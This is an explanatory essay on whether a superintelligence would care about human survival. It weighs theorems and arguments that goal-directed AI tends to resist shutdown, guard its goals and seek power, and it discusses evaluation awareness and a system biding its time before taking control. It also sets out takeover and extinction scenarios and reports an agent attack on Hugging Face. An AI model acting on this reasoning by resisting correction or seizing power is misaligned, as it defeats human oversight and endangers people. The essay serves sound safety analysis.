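# Whether we can learn if a superintelligence would be benevolent or indifferent to human survival before it is too late

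## The question and the two expectations

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether a superintelligence would care if people survive, and about whether anyone could learn the answer in time. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and science. Nobody has built one, but the leading AI companies say they are aiming for systems general enough to do anything a human can do. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligence would probably follow soon after.

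Some researchers expect AI systems to become more reliable, and better at doing what their makers intend, as they grow more capable. Others expect more capable systems to tend to protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their makers built them for. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks earned him a Nobel Prize, gave an example consistent with both expectations. As reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), a moderately intelligent system told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world to live in, and that getting rid of them was probably not the idea.

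That much fits the hopeful expectation, but Hinton added that a system may act to secure its own survival in order to finish its task, and that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them, with human well-being coming second at best. More intelligence should help a system understand what people meant, but most of the dispute is about whether it would then act on that understanding.

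### Goals and alignment

A final goal is something that a person or a system pursues for its own sake, the way most parents want their children to be happy. An instrumental goal is something they pursue because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of people filing their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they really care about.

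Describing a machine as having goals does not imply that it is conscious. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and another founder of the field, treats words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay of 11 September 2026, he says that a system that learns by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. This description is useful because it helps predict what the system will do.

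An AI system is aligned if it has the goals that its developers and users intend, and acts on them without serious harm to people. It is benevolent if it gives human survival and welfare real weight among its own goals. A system can be one without the other. An aligned system might do what its users ask, harmlessly, but have no further concern for people, and a benevolent system might overrule its users for what it took to be their own good. Hinton thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people out of the way where its task required it. A broader question is the sign of a system's intentions, meaning whether its goals would be good or bad for humanity if it acted on them with great power.

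Two claims by Bostrom have shaped the discussion. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a system could be excellent at planning and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones training is likely to produce.

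Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, because some things help achieve almost any final goal. The usual examples are staying in operation, gaining resources, and keeping one's final goals from being altered. Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent, other things equal, to be more likely to recognize that these things would help it achieve its goals.

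### Four things a superintelligence could be

A superintelligence could be benevolent, and Geoffrey Hinton would like developers to aim for this directly. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that he said in an interview on 19 October 2026 that people should make these systems "really care about us", and that in a talk the next day he compared the relationship he hopes for to that of a mother and her child. A mother is one example of a more capable party that reliably protects a weaker one, but researchers have no established method for building a system that would do the same.

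A superintelligence could be indifferent, with no wish to harm anyone but no concern for human survival for its own sake. People's fate would then depend on whether they were useful to it, in its way, or too unimportant to bother with.

A superintelligence could be hostile, with harm to people among its final goals. Hinton describes something close to this when he warns that a bad actor could give an AI system nefarious goals. Some of his other remarks describe indifference, though they sound like hostility. For instance, he says that a system may derive subgoals that cause it "to want to get rid of people". That system is indifferent under the definitions above, because removing people is only a means to its final goal, and it would drop the plan if another route served that goal better.

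A superintelligence could also be too inconsistent to have settled goals, working toward one thing on one occasion and something incompatible on the next. Bostrom remarks that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, those motivations may need to be integrated with the way it makes decisions, and nothing guarantees that training produces such integration. He also observes that people often let their own values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. Researchers can measure a related property in existing AI models called error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency rather than from a consistent tendency. A powerful system without settled goals could still do enormous damage, but there would be no fact for anyone to discover beforehand about whether it was benevolent or indifferent.

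Most researchers who worry about superintelligence worry about indifference rather than hatred, because hatred of people is a specific final goal that something would have to instill in the system. Bostrom compares artificial minds with space aliens. An alien from a social species might well resent free riders or care about its reputation, since evolution could have given it such motives. An artificial mind need not care about any of that, "not even to the slightest degree". Most imaginable goals, such as counting grains of sand, do not involve people, and a system with such a goal would have neither malice toward people nor affection to restrain it. Hinton's carbon dioxide case requires only a system with a task, enough power to carry it out, and no concern for the people in the way.

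Bostrom wrote in 2012, before companies began to train models on a large fraction of everything people have digitized. Bengio points out that the people who wrote the text in this data were pursuing goals, so a model that learns to imitate their writing reproduces patterns that reflect those goals. Human writing is full of kindness, spite and the love of power. A system that starts from it is not drawn at random from the space of possible minds, so both benevolence and hostility are somewhat less far-fetched than Bostrom's comparison suggests. We don't know how much of this human influence would survive in a superintelligence.

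### Who expects what

Views range from alignment being all but guaranteed to its being close to impossible with anything like present methods. *Senses of Alignment By Default* provides a useful scale, though it is an unsigned, undated post that LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, automatically rejected under its rule against machine-written text. On the most optimistic step, intelligence brings good behavior with it, so a misaligned superintelligence may not even be possible. According to the post, the psychologist Steven Pinker "appears to hold" this view, which amounts to denying the orthogonality thesis. On the next step, misalignment is possible, but ordinary commercial incentives prevent it because companies do not want to harm their customers or themselves. Further down the scale, alignment also requires a normal amount of concern for safety inside the companies,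 and then a special effort in research and policy. On the last step, even that effort is unlikely to be enough, and only radical limits on AI development would work.

The post places Yann LeCun, often named with Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, "probably" on the step about commercial incentives. This is an anonymous guess about LeCun, not his own statement, so it should not carry much weight.

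Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, holds the optimistic expectation. By late November 2025 he had made his case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, published under the username agarriga. He observes that developers keep applying more optimization pressure and getting smarter models, and that the models "just get better at following developer intent". He thinks models learn what is good and bad from human text, and that later training easily pushes them toward the good. He also thinks developers' existing tools will probably suffice. He quit his safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, according to Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*.

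Garriga-Alonso is less certain than the title *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* suggests. He calls himself "fairly convinced", and in the LessWrong copy he later marked a footnote about insider trading as naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post". Several readers there disputed his premise that current models are honest.

Bengio looks at the same families of models and expects the opposite trend. In a September 2026 essay, he warns that misbehavior could keep getting more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers revisit the principles they use to train the most advanced systems. He holds that the outcome "is not inevitable", and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop a different kind of AI. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* quotes him on 15 September 2026 calling the destruction of humanity "one extreme"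 among the possible results.

Hinton holds a similar view. In the September interview he said that people might be safer with a more intelligent system if its main concern were their well-being, but that this is not the case at present. He wants governments to have independent evaluators test the models, which suggests that he has not given up hope. He has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, a figure that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists with several others.

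Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the pessimistic extreme. In a position statement from December 2024, last revised in December 2025, their institute, MIRI, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI also says that governments can prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive policy response, and it does not claim that building an aligned superintelligence is impossible.

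MIRI and Garriga-Alonso disagree about much the same methods. He sees them working on current models and expects them to keep working. MIRI expects them to produce a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Whether the methods will work on a superintelligence is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger question. No current model settles it directly, because none is a superintelligence.

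### Finding out in time

People learn from failure with most technologies, and Garriga-Alonso thinks they can with alignment too. Transformer quotes him as saying that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, likewise argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. For most of the 2010s, many researchers had instead assumed that humanity would have to solve alignment on the first try.

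People might get only one try at superintelligence because there could be a point of no return, after which they can no longer correct, replace or stop a system whose goals prove bad. Discovering bad goals would help only if it happened before that point. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board on 9 September 2026, expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, Axios reports. Researchers disagree about when the point of no return would come and how much warning there would be.

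Whether a superintelligence would be benevolent or indifferent is a separate question from whether people could find out before the point of no return. A superintelligence could turn out to be benevolent even though no test could have shown it in advance, in which case humanity would have taken a risk and been lucky. Dangerous tendencies could also appear early, in systems too weak to do lasting harm. The pessimists would then be right about the tendency, but things might still end well because developers would have had time to stop or change their methods.

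Garriga-Alonso is hopeful on both questions. He thinks that models are basically aligned and that people can see this in the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, which he finds mostly honest. Leike thinks the problem is solvable but says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since their models "aren't really superhuman yet". His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem, overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, still lies ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a reason why the change might be abrupt. He says that once AI systems become more powerful than humans, they can take a radically wider range of actions, including deceiving people. If he is right, good behavior below that threshold is weaker evidence of good behavior above it than it seems.

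Bostrom thought people could predict something about a superintelligence before it existed, in three ways. If its designers know how to give it a chosen goal, it will pursue that goal. If it is based on a human template, it may inherit human motives. Even if nobody knows its final goals, instrumental convergence allows some predictions about the steps it would take to reach them. The first two are hard to apply to present models. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether designers can reliably give a model a chosen goal. Bostrom's point about inherited motives concerned a detailed emulation of a human brain, and a model trained on a great deal of human text is a much looser copy.

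That leaves several kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments can address systems that do not exist yet, but their premises may not fit the systems companies actually train. In controlled experiments, researchers place current models in invented situations, for example by telling a model that its developers are about to replace it, and record what it does. Comparisons of models of different sizes show whether a tendency grows or shrinks with capability. Released models and real incidents provide examples of behavior that no experimenter planned, such as the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal workings for signs of its goals, and they can survey experts, whose forecasts rest largely on the other kinds of evidence. All evidence from observing AI systems comes from systems weaker than a superintelligence.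 Some of those systems also show evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that someone is testing them, and may behave well in a test for reasons that do not apply outside it.

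## The theoretical case that capable systems will seek survival and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made an argument that applies to every system with a goal, which would include a superintelligence. His example was a robot that plays chess. He claimed that unless its makers took special precautions, the robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro thought these behaviors would come from the nature of systems with goals, without any programmer putting them in. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

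### From a goal to survival and resources

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper, defines an intelligent system as one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal can be anything, and the system can be a neural network or a theorem prover. To choose its actions, the system has to predict what would happen under each plan, and some plans affect the system itself. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play when it is turned off, so a plan in which it stays on serves its goal better.

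The same reasoning applies to the robot's goal. If someone rewrites a system that values books so that it burns them, its later actions will work against its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the rewrite. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and a system whose only goal is chess has no reason to care whether others lose them.

Bostrom reworked the argument four years later and was more careful about its conditions. Staying in operation is useful to an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future, even if the agent doesn't value survival for its own sake. He also thought that for software, keeping the goal intact is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program can make exact copies of itself. If so, an advanced system might let someone delete one running copy but still resist retraining.

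Both men allowed exceptions. An agent might make honoring its agreements a new final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals. It might come to value retaliation to deter attackers. It might also discard a part of its goal that takes a lot of resources to store and will probably never matter. These cases are unusual, and in most of them the agent changes its goals because the change serves the goals it already has.

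Even an agent with a modest goal could keep seeking resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it can use more resources to keep checking. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as testing doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about and no other action has a higher expected value. The example is fairly artificial, and even a slight preference for leaving things alone would stop the agent. Bostrom also says that an agent without readily available technology, or with competitors as strong as itself, may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources.

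His conclusion affects whether people could find out in time. Suppose a system's only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. While it depends on people for electricity and hardware, promoting human welfare may be the best way to get more decimals, so it would behave well. If it later expected to calculate more decimals by destroying the human species, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had stayed the same. Even a long record of genuine cooperation would therefore give people very little evidence of how such a system would act once it no longer needed them.

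Omohundro also made a stronger claim, that self-improving systems will come to act as if they maximized a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He argued that inconsistent agents lose out. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up anywhere better by their own standards. Other agents can exploit this inconsistency, so a system able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to fix it in advance. Bostrom was less impressed by such arguments, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs incoherent. The disagreement matters because most of the mathematical work on the subject assumes that agents maximize utility.

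### Counting outcomes

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and four co-authors, tries to make the phrase "almost any goal" exact. In a small example that illustrates the main idea, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The agent assigns a value to each of the four outcomes and pursues the one it values most. An observer knows only that each value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

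No outcome is favored in advance, so each of the four has a 1 in 4 chance of having the highest value. Shutdown is therefore best in one case out of four, and staying on is best in the other three. If an agent that stays on can reach n outcomes, there are n + 1 in all, counting shutdown, and staying on is best with probability n/(n + 1). Staying on is more likely to be best because it gives the agent more outcomes to choose from, even if the agent places no value on its own existence.

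Resisting shutdown may also lower the agent's payoff, for example if the agent has to deceive or fight its operators. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and resisting lowers the payoff by 0.25, the chance that resisting is still worthwhile is 0.75 − (1 − 0.25^(n+1))/(n + 1).

| Outcomes available if the agent stays on | Staying on is best, at no cost | Staying on is best, at a cost of 0.25 |
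|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 65% |
| 99 | 99% | 74% |

If resisting shutdown carries a penalty of 0.25, the share of agents that resist never exceeds 75 percent, however many outcomes there are, because an agent that values shutdown at more than 0.75 cannot gain enough to offset the penalty. So even in this simple model, the claim that most goals favor staying on is different from the claim that most agents will resist shutdown.

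The theorem concerns agents that act over many steps. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets it out clearly. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent collects a reward in each state it visits, and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The rewards don't need to be drawn independently. Any list of rewards for the four outcomes in the example, say 5, 2, 1 and 0, can be shuffled in 24 ways. The 5 lands on shutdown in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, which is again three quarters.

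More generally, suppose one action leads to a region that, after some relabeling of states, contains everything another action leads to, and the agent has no other way into either region. Then at least as many shuffles favor the action that leads to more options as favor the other. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that leads only back to itself, and nearly any region where an agent can keep acting contains a copy of such a state.

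Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power is about the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well placed an agent is to get whatever it might want. The definition does not refer to other people, so an agent could gain power without taking any from them.

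In the theory, the action that leads to more power also need not be the one more likely to be optimal. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves this with a small environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. (The 3/4 is an average value, unrelated to the 3 cases in 4 above.) For example, a long road might lead to three towns and a short road to only two of them. The long road keeps more options open, but a traveler who already knows where to go will take the short road whenever it leads there, which is two times in three if each town is equally likely to be the destination.

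The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Its conclusion also states that the results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. In his thesis, though, Turner (2022) wrote that an agent would "very probably resist correction" because most agent goals conflict with human ones.

In the same year, Turner and Tadepalli pointed out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal at collecting reward. They extended the analysis to a wider range of decision-making, including optimal choice, random choice and choices learned from experience. Turner now considers his earlier focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment, and thinks the later paper is more likely to apply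 to realistic systems. The newer result still concerns a whole family of goals and doesn't show which of them a particular system has.

### When training chooses the goals

The count depends on treating the shuffles as equally likely, but developers do not choose a system's goals at random. Suppose that training makes shutdown on request the agent's most valued outcome 95 percent of the time. Staying on is then best in the other 5 percent of cases, whether it offers three outcomes or three million, because the percentage depends only on how reliable the training is.

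Thorstad makes this point with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He assigns a value of 1 to helping her and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would give a person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list could make the assignments that favor crime vastly outnumber the others. But this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't make every assignment equally likely. He argues that reasonably good training of an intelligent system wouldn't either.

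Thorstad is right that the count alone gives no probability for a trained system. But training cannot separate two goals that fit it equally well. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting the keys, because both goals fitted its training. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks this kind of error becomes less likely as systems get more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and he notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

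In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár built a version of the power-seeking argument around this gap. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), they assume that an agent ends up with some goal compatible with its training, and argue that it is then likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical rather than experimental. An obvious remedy is to include shutdown in the training, which should help with shutdowns that resemble the training examples. It is harder to train on a shutdown in which the system gives up a real chance of controlling its own future, because a developer would have to either give it that chance or fool it into believing it had one.

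### Biases without guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's claim, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks what instrumental rationality would then lead the agent to do.

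Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would be biased toward some kinds of choice, but not guaranteed to make them. According to Clark, who quotes the published version, these include biases toward keeping one's present desires and toward choices that leave more options for later. Gallow finds no such bias toward survival, and concludes that we should not give "better than even odds" to the agent choosing what promotes her own survival.

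This is consistent with the worked example, in which staying on is best three times out of four, because all of that advantage comes from the extra outcomes. In the first row of the table, where staying on leads to just one outcome, the odds are even. Any tendency to favor survival therefore has to come from what the agent could do with the time. Gallow's result shows that assuming survival always brings more possible outcomes builds the conclusion into the setup.

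He also questions whether an agent that prefers to keep its options open would turn against people. Getting rid of humanity might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. This seems true of a system that has some use for human company or labor. But treating a system's goals as random does not settle how far this would protect people from an indifferent superintelligence that could replace what they provide.

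A modest bias is only somewhat reassuring, because a system with a 55 percent chance of seeking power would be a bad risk if it could succeed. Gallow's finding therefore weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default more than it weakens the claim that the risk is serious.

### Agents within reach of near-total power

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends what he calls a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea, using weaker assumptions than Turner's about the environment and the agent's goals. He represents an agent's future as a tree in which the agent chooses some branches and chance decides the others. Each strategy assigns a probability to every final outcome, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

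His agents maximize expected utility, and he defines what it means for their goals to be random. Swapping the values of any two outcomes must not change the probabilities. No pattern of values can be ruled out in advance except valuing all outcomes equally, since the agent must care about something. These conditions describe an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals, rather than how anyone would make an agent.

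Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He applies this to survival by supposing that a destroyed agent gets the same lottery it would get by surviving and doing nothing. Surviving then offers every lottery that being destroyed does, and usually more. An agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the position with more lotteries.

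Much depends on that supposition, which fails if staying on closes off something the agent values, such as its operators' trust. Tarsney admits that most real choices involve tradeoffs of this sort, and in those cases it isn't always possible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a 1/9 chance, or raise any one to a 1/4 chance, leaving each of the others with 1/12. An agent that is happy with nine outcomes and dreads the tenth should rule out the tenth, while an agent that wants only one should raise its chance to 1/4. Without knowing what sort of goals an agent has, an observer can't predict which kind of power it will prefer, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of positions by power gets around this.

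The problem shrinks for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for a maximizer, whatever it values, because it can bring about its favorite outcome. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most maximizing agents unless they can already expect things to go very well without it or seeking it would mean giving up a great deal. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to total control and pursuing power is risky, he thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little.

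So the theory is weakest for the systems that people can test and strongest for a superintelligence. In the table, an agent that becomes more capable moves down the rows because it can do more by staying on. It may also move from the right-hand column toward the middle one, because it may be able to resist with less effort. These changes in the agent's circumstances could raise the share of random goals that favor resistance from 28 percent to 99 percent, even if the goals themselves stayed the same. Tests on the weaker system would not have revealed a hidden wish for power, because it might not have had one.

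Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of them. An agent might also be so averse to power itself that it would refuse power even when it would be useful. And power need not come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever any other suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and are unwilling to defer to one another.

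### Why usefulness is not yet pursuit

Thorstad thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence run together three claims: that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, that many intelligent agents would actually pursue power, and that they would pursue so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next, because agents might not pursue power even if it would be useful to them, or might pursue too little of it to cause a catastrophe.

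He illustrates the gap with his own case. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly any try to take over the world. To argue that an AI system would cause a catastrophe because resources are useful to it, one must also show that it would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humans losing control.

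This seems correct, and it identifies what the informal argument leaves out. Omohundro's robot has no goals besides chess. If it also gave heavy weight to human welfare, power would still be useful to it, but taking power from people would conflict with its own goals. Those who expect catastrophe have to argue that training will fail to make systems give enough weight to human welfare, and Thorstad finds their arguments for this unconvincing. He agrees that systems will be misaligned to some degree, but some misalignment would be harmless, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

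In support, he describes asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect every living person with tumors to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. The exchange is decent evidence that a language model can recognize limits that people leave unspoken, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, because the model gave up nothing by answering this way. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a system that understands morality very well but has other goals.

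Thorstad separately objects that the counting method has an implausible consequence. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and staying in the world offers three outcomes, the agent goes to Dreamland in 10 out of 13 cases by the earlier calculation. Taken at face value, the theorem implies that telling every agent about Dreamland would prevent power-seeking.

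Nobody should believe that it would work. A sensible agent would presumably value all the ways of counting sheep about equally, so their values would not vary independently and there would be no reason to count them separately. But a defender of the theorem who says this can no longer count the outcomes of staying on without first asking which differences the agent cares about. The objection is weaker against Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't rely on counting outcomes. A robot that cares about chess has a reason to stay out of Dreamland, however many outcomes Dreamland contains, because there is no chess there. The pull toward survival comes from having a goal that concerns the outside world, and whether a system has such a goal depends on the particular system.

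He also objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which in the usual argument for catastrophe explains why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take control, but not why the system would try. The objection is fair when the concern is extinction. But resistance to shutdown would still be a serious problem for a developer who needs to correct a faulty system, even if the system had no further ambitions.

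### What would have to be true of real systems

The theory gives good reason to believe that a system has an incentive to keep operating, keep its goals and gain resources if it consistently pursues goals about the world over long periods and nothing else it values stands in the way. The incentive is stronger when the system is more likely to succeed and would give up less by trying. Mathematics can't show that any real system meets these conditions.

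The theoretical case leaves open how long a system's goals last. A model that aims only to complete its current reply gains little from securing next year's electricity, but an interruption could set back a model that manages a project for months. The case also depends on whether a system's goals are consistent. A system without settled goals may find resources useful on any given day, but it has no lasting plan to protect. The theorems assume consistency from the start, and Tarsney himself doubts the standard argument that powerful optimization must produce it.

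The danger also depends on what else the system values and how reliably those values hold in situations its training didn't include. Optimists and pessimists probably differ most on this point. Someone who expects training to instill robust concern for people, or robust willingness to accept correction, can agree with every theorem here without being alarmed.

Researchers can begin to examine all of these properties in existing models, but they will need to be careful about what causes the behavior they observe. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) distinguishes behavior that follows from the end people have imposed on a system from similar behavior that arises by accident, through a chance combination of training, instructions and infrastructure. A model might block its own shutdown because it has worked out that it can't finish its task otherwise, or because it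 is imitating a story in which a robot does so. Only the first case fits Omohundro's argument, and only in that case should the behavior change as the model's opportunities grow.

Those opportunities are the hardest thing to study ahead of time. Present systems depend on people for hardware and electricity, and most attempts to seize control would fail. Under these conditions, a system that cared about people would leave them in charge, but so would a competent, indifferent system that was waiting for better odds.

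## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would let people live

Suppose that a superintelligence is indifferent to human survival, no longer needs people, and can't be stopped. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would not leave people alone the way most of us leave most ants alone. His argument covers only a system that doesn't care about people at all. He treats whether real systems would care a little as a separate question.

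### From indifference to extinction

People might be a threat to an indifferent superintelligence. They probably couldn't defeat it on their own, but people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious competitor. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people who are trying to avoid being monitored.

Christiano replied in a comment under Soares's post that this reason matters mainly for weaker systems. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion. Another commenter pointed out that running several superintelligent guards for every person would take little energy compared with keeping that person alive. If they are right, the danger from this motive is greatest during a takeover or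 just after it, when a system is strong enough to attack but could still lose.

People also live on resources that a system could use for something else. Plants and animals contain a lot of energy, though much less than the Sun. Soares points out that this difference is irrelevant to an indifferent system, because it can harvest both. It would have reason to harvest the living world as long as that yielded more energy than it took to collect.

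Finally, people could die as a side effect of industry. If a system surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all the Sun's light, Earth would freeze. Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate first. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt adds that industry could boil the oceans or take the planet apart.

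Greenblatt is one of the main critics of the claim that a takeover by misaligned AI would almost certainly kill everyone. But he agrees with Soares about pure indifference. He expects everyone would die, probably through industrial expansion, if AI systems had effectively all the power, didn't care about people, and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. They disagree mostly about how likely it is that a system would have no reason to spare people.

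### What it would cost to spare Earth

A common reply is that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from 2024, works out what leaving Earth its sunlight would cost. Earth blocks a disc of light with area πR², where R is the planet's radius. By the time the Sun's light gets this far, it has spread over a sphere with area 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun. Earth's share is therefore

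πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. A system that collected all the Sun's energy and left a gap for Earth would lose about a seventieth of a second's worth of output per year.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with a fortune of about $170 billion, for the same share of his money, which comes to $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he will send it to anyone who asks. He would spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted it, but his wealth explains very little about why he wants it. Similarly, the fact that sparing people would take few resources doesn't give an indifferent system a reason to do it.

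Keeping people alive could take even less energy than leaving Earth as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, not counting the energy lost in growing food. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky uses the figure to argue that the size of the solar system hardly matters. Even a much smaller one would have enough energy to keep everyone alive, but a superintelligence would have no reason to use it for that unless it cared about people.

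Sparing people would also delay a system's expansion, and Greenblatt thinks this is probably the larger loss. He guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The system would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Christiano guesses between a billionth and a trillionth. Nobody can check these numbers, but they would have to be too low by a huge factor for sparing people to be a significant loss to a system with no rivals.

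Competition could make an AI system lose much more by sparing people. If several systems are fighting or racing one another, a few days' head start might decide which of them gets most of the resources, even though the delay from sparing people would barely reduce what they get as a group. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An impatient system, one that values resources now much more than resources later, might also refuse to wait a month.

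The sunlight calculation therefore supports both sides. A system that gets nothing from human survival has no reason to give up even a billionth of its resources for it, but a system that values human survival at slightly more than that has enough reason to spare people.

### Trade

Trade could give even an indifferent system a reason to keep people alive. The usual argument rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's result that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania.

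| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each, alone | Hours for 30 of each, with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. The trade saves Freedonia an hour, even though its workers are faster at both jobs.

The calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. Freedonia gains an hour by trading, but it might gain more by taking Sylvania's land and growing its own wheat. For a superintelligence to gain more by trading with people than by taking their sunlight, people would have to use that sunlight to produce more of what it wants than it could produce itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

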